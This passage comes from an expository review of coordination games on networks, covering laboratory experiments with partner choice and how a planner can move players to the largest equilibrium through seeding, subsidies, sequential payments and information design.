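Charness and colleagues also ran the book-buying game, in which a player wants to buy only if no neighbour does. Equilibria with two buyers had the highest total payoff, 400 points, compared with 350 for those with three. On all three networks in this part of the experiment, 88% of choices matched one particular equilibrium with three buyers. If one of those buyers fails to buy, only that person loses access to a book, whereas in an equilibrium with two buyers, one person's mistake also hurts others.

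One of the networks was a line of five players, A-B-C-D-E. It has no odd cycle, so the game becomes supermodular if we rank buying as the higher action for A, C and E and the lower one for B and D. Players reached the largest equilibrium under this order, where A, C and E buy. This equilibrium is not Pareto-best, because A, C and E would prefer the one where B and D buy.

#### Circles, lattices and clusters

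Earlier experiments compared networks on which everyone had the same number of neighbours. Charness and colleagues describe one by Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998), in which each player had two neighbours, either in a closed group of three or on a circle of eight. The closed groups quickly reached the Pareto-best equilibrium, while the circles eventually reached the risk-dominant one. The share of neighbours a player needs cannot explain this difference, because it was the same in both.

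A closed group may do better because its members all see and respond to the same few people. On a circle, each of a player's neighbours also responds to someone else. Two later experiments are consistent with this explanation. Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2002) gave each of 16 players four neighbours and found more efficient play on a circle, where neighbours often shared neighbours, than on a lattice, where they did not. Cassar (2007) found the most efficient play on a "small-world" network, which combines local clusters with a few long-distance links.

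But *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) did not find this effect in a stag hunt, a two-action game with a safe equilibrium and a riskier, better one. The game is supermodular because the risky action becomes more attractive when a neighbour takes it. Players reached the better outcome no more often on a clustered network than on a random one, although computer simulations had predicted that they would. The simulated players responded only to their neighbours' last actions, but real players followed a different rule. Simulations using that rule matched the laboratory results.

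### Choosing one's partners

In the networks above, players could not avoid a neighbour who chose the low action. Riedl and colleagues let players choose their partners in the minimum-effort game. In each round, players chose an effort and proposed links, and two players interacted only if both wanted to. A player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among themselves and their partners, multiplied by the share of the group they interacted with.

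Groups of 8 and 24 quickly reached the Pareto-best outcome, with everyone at effort 7 and linked to everyone else. Players earned 40 to 60% more than in fixed groups. The payoffs show why exclusion worked. Suppose one player in a group of 24 chooses effort 1 and everyone else chooses 7. A hard worker who keeps that player as a partner earns 10 points, while one who drops them earns 22/23 of 130 points, or about 124. The excluded player earns nothing until someone accepts them again. In the early rounds, hard workers excluded the others, who then raised their efforts, and exclusion eventually became unnecessary.

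*Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), the published version, adds that partner choice helps even when exclusion does not materially affect the excluded player. Protecting hard workers from a low minimum therefore seems to matter apart from any punishment.

When players can choose their partners, the game is no longer supermodular if proposing a link counts as the higher action, because a low-effort player who accepts a link reduces the new partner's gain from working hard. Partner choice also creates many more equilibria, including some in which separate groups choose different efforts. Judging by the number of equilibria, we would expect coordination to become harder.

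In *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2021) found a similar contrast in a stag hunt. The vast majority of players with fixed partners quickly settled on the inefficient outcome, but letting players choose their partners freely led to better outcomes.

Dropping a partner is easy in these experiments because players are anonymous and their links have no value outside the game. Leaving a colleague or relative is harder, so exclusion may work less well in workplaces and families. People who risk a month's income may also be less willing to try the high action first than players in these experiments, who have little money at stake. Charness and colleagues' players earned about 16 euros each, and similar sums are still common. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), for instance, 606 students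 earned an average of $32.28 for sessions of about 90 minutes.

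## How can a network be moved from a low equilibrium to the largest one?

In the eight-player game, if nobody has adopted, nobody will, even though six players would gain by adopting together. A planner who wants to move them can make a few players adopt, lower the cost of adopting, pay some players to go first, or control what players learn about the cost.

### Seeding

Seeding means making a few players adopt and preventing them from dropping out while the others respond. A company might do this by giving its program to selected people for free. Suppose the planner seeds players 1, 2 and 5. Player 3 then has two adopting neighbours and joins, player 4 joins because of 3 and 5, and player 6 joins because of 4 and 5. The planner can now release the seeds. Each has two adopting neighbours, so none wants to leave, and the network stays at {1,2,3,4,5,6}.

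Two seeds are not enough because the network has too few links. Each player who joins needs links to at least two earlier adopters, and each link counts only for the player who adopts later, so no two players can rely on the same link. If both seeds are among players 1 to 6, players 7 and 8 never join, and the other four would need eight links among the six players, who have only seven. If player 7 or 8 is a seed, at least five of players 1 to 6 must join, which takes ten links, but the whole network has nine.

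Which three players the planner picks also matters:

| Seeds | Players who join | Adopters after the seeds are released |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4, 6 | {1,2,3,4,5,6} |
| 2, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 6 | {1,2,3,4,5,6} |
| 3, 4, 6 | 5 | {4,5,6} |
| 1, 2 | 3 | {1,2,3} |

Players 3, 4 and 6 are a poor choice of seeds, even though they have the most neighbours and the highest centrality. Players 1 and 2 are neighbours, and each has only one other neighbour, so neither ever adopts unless at least one of them is a seed. Of the 20 ways to choose three seeds from players 1 to 6, 12 lead to the largest equilibrium.

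#### Groups that block adoption

Players 1 and 2 are a small example of what *Contagion* (Morris 2000) calls a cohesive group. A group is p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of their neighbours inside it. If players adopt when at least a share q of their neighbours do, a group whose members all have more than 1 − q of their neighbours inside it will never adopt unless the planner seeds one of them, because each member has less than a share q of their neighbours outside. Such groups are the only obstacle to full adoption, because if adoption stops before it reaches everyone, the remaining players form one.

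Morris asks when an action can spread from a finite group to an infinite population in which each player has finitely many neighbours. It can't if players adopt only when more than half of their neighbours have. Each new adopter then removes more links between adopters and non-adopters than they add, since most of their neighbours have already adopted. The number of these links starts out finite and falls with every adoption, so only finitely many players can join. At lower thresholds, adoption spreads most easily when players' surroundings are similar and the number of players within a given distance grows slowly as that distance increases.

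The number of seeds needed varies widely between finite networks. Como and colleagues work out several examples in which players adopt if at least half of their neighbours do. On a square grid of 100 by 100 players, a diagonal of 100 seeds converts all 10,000. The players beside the diagonal each have two seeds as neighbours, so they adopt first, and adoption then spreads outwards. If the same 10,000 players were all linked to one another, the planner would need 5,000 seeds.

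When everyone is linked to everyone else but thresholds differ, Como and colleagues show that the best players to seed are those with the highest thresholds. Suppose five people need 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 other adopters before they adopt. If the planner seeds the first person, nobody follows, because the next needs two adopters. If the planner seeds one of the last two, the other four join one by one. Counting seeds leaves out differences in cost, and the players with the highest thresholds may also be the most expensive to seed.

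#### Finding a smallest seed set

It is easy to test a given seed set by holding the seeds fixed and running best responses. Finding the smallest set that works is much harder. Como and colleagues prove that deciding whether some set of a given size works is NP-complete.

The proof turns a logical formula into a network where players follow the majority. Each variable gets two linked players, one for "true" and one for "false". Each clause gets a player linked to the three variable players that would each make it true, and to one extra player shared by all clauses. The proof also adds players with only one neighbour, so that each variable's pair needs a seed in or next to it. The planner has one seed per variable and one for the extra player, and so has to pick true or false for each variable. A clause player adopts once two of its four neighbours have. The extra player is one of them, so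 the clause player adopts only if the chosen values make its clause true. The seeds convert the whole network exactly when the chosen values make the whole formula true.

Adding seeds one at a time, always choosing the one that converts the most players, works badly here. In the eight-player game no single seed converts anyone, so the rule gives no basis for choosing the first seed. Como and colleagues contrast this with a model by Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, in which thresholds are random and the planner maximises the expected number of adopters from a fixed number of seeds. In their model, the expected benefit of an extra seed shrinks as the seed set grows, so the rule does reasonably well.

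Their own algorithm starts with everyone adopting and works backwards. At each step it picks a player at random and checks whether that player would want to adopt, given the current adopters. If so, the player drops out if they are currently an adopter, or rejoins with a small probability ε if they are not. Otherwise nothing changes. Every set of adopters the algorithm visits is a working seed set, because the players who dropped out would rejoin in reverse order.

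Suppose we run it on players 1 to 6 and it first drops players 3 and 4. Players 1, 2, 5 and 6 now have one adopting neighbour each, so it cannot drop anyone else and has four seeds when three would be enough. The occasional returns let it leave such sets. In the long run it visits each working set with probability proportional to ε raised to the number of seeds, so for small ε it spends most of its time at the smallest sets, though it is not guaranteed to reach them quickly.

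Como and colleagues tested the algorithm on random networks of up to 70 players who follow the majority, and checked the results for small networks against an exhaustive search. On the larger networks, they also tried seeding the same number of players, chosen for having the most neighbours, but this converted only about 30% of the network.

### Lowering the cost

If the planner lowers the cost of adopting from 1.5 to 0.9, a player will adopt once one neighbour has. A single seed anywhere in the network then leads all eight players to adopt. But nobody adopting is still an equilibrium, and a uniform cut removes that equilibrium only if it pushes the cost below 0.

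The cut can be temporary. If the cost returns to 1.5 after everyone has adopted, players 8 and 7 leave and the other six stay. The subsidy costs 0.6 per adopter while it lasts, or 4.8 for all eight.

A cut also makes it harder for groups to block adoption. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, describe a game in which two neighbours earn 1 each by matching on an old action and 1 + α each by matching on a new one. A player is willing to switch when at least a share 1/(2 + α) of their neighbours have switched. With α = 0, a group can hold on to the old action if every member has at least half of their neighbours inside the group. With α = 2, every member needs at least three quarters. Once a group has adopted the new action, it can then keep it, whatever outsiders do, if every member has at least a quarter of their neighbours inside.

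To choose a uniform cut, the planner needs to know roughly how many neighbours players require, but needs little detail about the network. However, the subsidy also goes to players who would have adopted without it.

### Paying players in sequence

Targeted payments can remove the empty equilibrium altogether. The planner puts the players in an order and pays each one just enough to adopt even if nobody later in the order does:

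| Player | Earlier neighbours | Payoff if only earlier players adopt | Payment (just over) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4, 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Player 1 now adopts regardless of what the others do. Player 2 can work this out and adopts too, then player 3, and so on, so the only remaining equilibrium is {1,2,3,4,5,6}. The planner pays just over 3.0 in total, and the players earn 5.0 before counting the payments. The payments are needed only to guarantee this outcome, since players who trusted one another to adopt would do so without them.

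Economists call this divide and conquer. In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) studies a principal who contracts separately with several agents whose trades affect one another. He asks what changes if the principal cannot pick the equilibrium or has to offer everyone the same contract. Both restrictions matter for the two colleagues who each pay 0.5 to learn a program that is worth 1 if both use it. Paying one of them just over 0.5 is enough to get both to learn it, because the other then gains by following. If the payments had to be equal and public, both would have to get that amount.

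So identical people get different pay for doing the same thing. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) shows that this can be optimal for a team whose efforts determine whether a project succeeds. All members must receive different rewards if and only if the technology has increasing returns, meaning that each person's effort adds more when more of the others work. Vives and Vravosinos point out that the people at the top of the ranking get the most because they must be willing to work when almost nobody else does.

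#### Can the planner pay less?

In the table, players 3 and 6 would each gain 0.5 from adopting even if nobody later in the order did. If the planner can charge each of them a fee of almost 0.5, the net cost falls to just over 2.0. With such fees the order no longer matters, because the payoffs in the third column add up to −2, the potential of {1,2,3,4,5,6}, in any order. Without fees, 3.0 is the least any order can cost. The five players after the first have seven earlier neighbours in total, one for each link, so they keep a surplus of at least 1.0 between them.

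Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* generalises this to weighted potential games, where a player's gain from a move is the change in a common potential multiplied by that player's own weight. The optimal scheme ranks agents from the lowest weight to the highest, and it is optimal under every assumption about which equilibrium players will reach that is more pessimistic than expecting the outcome with the highest potential.

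A guarantee against losses can cost the planner far less than a bonus, because the payment depends on what others do. Suppose the planner promises players 1 to 6 that anyone who adopts will end up with at least 0.01, whatever happens. Adopting is then always better than staying out, so all six adopt, each earns at least 0.5, and the planner pays nothing. The guarantee works only if the planner can observe how many of a player's neighbours adopt and everyone believes that the planner could cover the losses.

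*Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (Yuan 2026) proposes a different scheme for teams. Each member publicly chooses one of two messages, "collaborate" or "monopolize", and the messages together determine everyone's bonus if the project succeeds. The scheme secures full effort at the lowest possible cost, with equal and public bonuses. The prediction relies on players ruling out weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Divide and conquer assumes less, because players only need to rule out strategies that are always worse.

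A planner can choose the right seeds knowing only the network and how many adopting neighbours each player needs, but to set the right payments in sequence, the planner must also know how much money each player stands to lose.

### Choosing what players learn

Sometimes the planner can't change payoffs but knows something about them that the players don't. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, ask what such a planner can achieve by deciding in advance who will learn what. They assume players then settle on the smallest equilibrium, the one this planner likes least.

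Moving a network to its largest equilibrium depends on a condition called sequential obedience. Suppose the planner draws a random order of players and advises them one by one to adopt. Players know how the planner draws the order but don't see their own place in it. The condition holds if every player who gets this advice strictly prefers to follow it, even when expecting only the players earlier in the order to adopt. This is a randomised version of divide and conquer, in which uncertainty about one's place partly replaces payments.

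Morris and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and, with a few others, sufficient, including that there is some chance of a situation in which adopting is best for every player regardless of what the others do. The first condition is easy to check in games with a potential, such as the eight-player game. If the payoffs are known almost for certain, information alone can secure an outcome only if no smaller set of adopters has a higher potential. At a cost of 1.5, the empty profile has a higher potential than {1,2,3,4,5,6}, so if the players already know the cost, information alone cannot move them from the empty profile to that set.

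It can help a great deal if they don't. Leave out players 7 and 8, and suppose the cost is 1.5 with probability 90% and −0.5 with probability 10%, perhaps because the program may turn out to be useful to someone working alone. The planner always encourages adoption when the cost is low, and sometimes when it is high. How often this succeeds depends on how high the average cost can be, given the encouragement:

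| Planner's situation | Highest average cost | Chance that all six adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Players choose the equilibrium the planner prefers | 2 | 100% |
| Players choose the smallest equilibrium, private messages | 7/6 | just under 60% |
| Players choose the smallest equilibrium, public announcement | 0 | just over 13% |

A public announcement does badly because everyone learns the same thing. Unless the average cost is below 0, nobody wants to adopt first, so it remains an equilibrium for nobody to adopt.

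The planner can get around this with private messages. The planner draws a whole number from a very spread-out distribution and a random order of the players. Each player's message is the number plus their place in the order. The planner makes players with the lowest messages almost sure that the cost is low, so they adopt regardless of what the others do. A player with the next message knows this, but can't tell whether they are early or late in the order. If the order tends to put well-connected players first, each player can expect 7/6 neighbours to have lower messages, so adopting is worthwhile when the average cost is just below 7/6. The same reasoning then applies to each higher message in turn.

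In an example from Morris and colleagues, two investors have costs of 7 and 8, and each earns 3 more if the other invests. A good state and a bad state are equally likely, and the good state adds 9 to the return on investing. If the planner could pick the equilibrium, an average of 1.9 investors would invest. If the worst equilibrium is played, the best design gets an average of 1.5 to invest, and either both invest or neither does, even though their costs differ. Morris and colleagues prove more generally that all-or-nothing outcomes are best for the planner, provided that players are not too different and the planner doesn't strongly favour partial adoption.

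These designs require the planner to know the probabilities and commit to the message rule in advance. Players must follow long chains of reasoning about one another and keep their messages to themselves. Morris and colleagues show that if players might share messages in the way that is worst for the planner, the planner can do no better than a public announcement. In the example, this cuts the chance of adoption from 60% to 13%, which is a serious weakness on a network where colleagues talk to each other.

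A planner may do better by also choosing the order in which players move and receive information. Vives and Vravosinos cite a result by Sato (2023) that, under certain conditions, this lets the planner guarantee the outcome that would otherwise require players to pick the planner's favourite equilibrium.

#### Secret bonuses

The planner can also reduce the payments needed by controlling what players know about them. Suppose the cost of adopting is known to be 1.5 and the planner privately offers each of players 1 to 6 the same bonus of just over 1/3 for adopting. This lowers each player's net cost to just below 7/6, so {1,2,3,4,5,6} has the highest potential. Players must also believe there is a tiny chance someone has received a bonus large enough to adopt alone, and the planner must control what they believe about one another's bonuses, as with the messages above. The bonuses total just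 over 2.0, compared with 3.0 for public payments. Halac and colleagues first derived this kind of scheme for teams, and Morris and colleagues show that it follows from sequential obedience. No secret scheme can cost less than 2.0 in this example, because the potential of {1,2,3,4,5,6} would then be below that of the empty profile.

### When the planner is unsure of the thresholds

Mistakes about thresholds affect seeding and payments differently. If player 4 needs three adopting neighbours instead of two, adoption from seeds 1, 2 and 5 stops at player 3, because players 4 and 6 each wait for the other to adopt. Seeds 2, 4 and 5 work with either threshold, because all three of player 4's neighbours have adopted by the time the planner releases the seeds. A planner who knows only a range for each threshold can plan for the highest values, because lower thresholds never make adoption spread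 less.

Payments are more sensitive than the choice of seeds to small errors in estimated costs. If everyone's cost could be anything from 1.5 to 1.7, players still need two adopting neighbours, so the choice of seeds doesn't change. But to be safe the planner must pay player 1 just over 1.7, and players 2, 4 and 5 just over 0.7 each, which raises the total payment from 3.0 to 3.8.

Thresholds may also change while adoption is spreading. In *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*, Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021) let each player's threshold vary over time within known bounds, and ask when players who update one at a time are certain to end up all taking the same action. The main condition is that, for every split of the players between the two actions, at least one player would want to switch whatever their threshold within its bounds. If this fails,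 some split is an equilibrium for some thresholds within the bounds, and players can get stuck there. If it holds, players reach a common action with probability one from any starting point. They stay there if no one's threshold can become so extreme that they would ignore their neighbours.

Three players who are all linked to one another meet both conditions as long as each always follows the other two when those two agree. In any split, one player faces two who agree and so joins them, and it doesn't matter how a player responds when the other two disagree. The eight-player network doesn't meet both conditions, even with fixed, known thresholds, because {1,2,3} can adopt while everyone else stays out. The conditions guarantee only that players will agree. Whether they all adopt or all stay out can still depend on where they start and who moves first.
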